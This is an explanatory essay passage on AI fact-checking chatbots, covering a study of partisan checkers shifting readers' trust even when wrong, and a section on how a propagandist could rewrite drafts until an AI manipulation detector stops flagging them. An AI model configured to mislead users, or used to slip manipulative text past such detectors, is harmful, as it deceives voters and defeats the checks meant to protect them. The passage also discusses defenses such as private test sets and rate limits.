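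Whoever controls a popular AI fact-checker could use it to mislead people as well as correct them. In a study by He, Horne and Nevo, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after discussing them with an AI fact-checker. One version used left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning view, and another did the same for the right. Both changed people's trust in the right direction when their verdicts were correct, even among people with opposing political views, but they also changed people's trust when their verdicts were wrong.

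Rival partisan checkers seem likely, because the preliminary research also found that Republicans on X tended to prefer Grok, whose makers set out to make it "not woke". In the experiment, people accepted corrections of false headlines about equally well from either side's chatbot, so this split may matter less than it seems. But both chatbots had been told to cite sources and include professional fact-checks where possible, and a campaign that wanted to protect its own false claims could leave out those instructions. If two checkers then gave opposite verdicts on the same speech, many voters would probably believe the one they already liked, and lying would do the speaker little harm.

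### Evading the flags

A propagandist can run a draft through the same checker his readers use and rewrite it until the flags disappear. If a detector catches 90% of manipulative sentences and each rewrite has an independent 10% chance of escaping, 20 attempts give him an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. The real chance is probably lower because rewrites of the same sentence are similar, but AI makes it easy to try hundreds. Detectors of AI-generated content have already proved easy to fool. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found such detectors at six of 13 companies and fooled all but one.

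Keeping the detector secret would make this harder but give readers less reason to trust it. A developer could publish the rules and keep some test examples private. Limiting how many drafts one person can check would also help, though it would inconvenience honest writers who want to correct their work.

Source checks are harder to evade by rewording, because the writer needs a source that supports the claim. He could invent a study and publish it on a respectable-looking website, but that takes more work and leaves evidence that others can find. If he drops the claim instead, his readers are better off. He could then use true facts that favour his side, and a tool that checks only what he wrote won't show what he left out.
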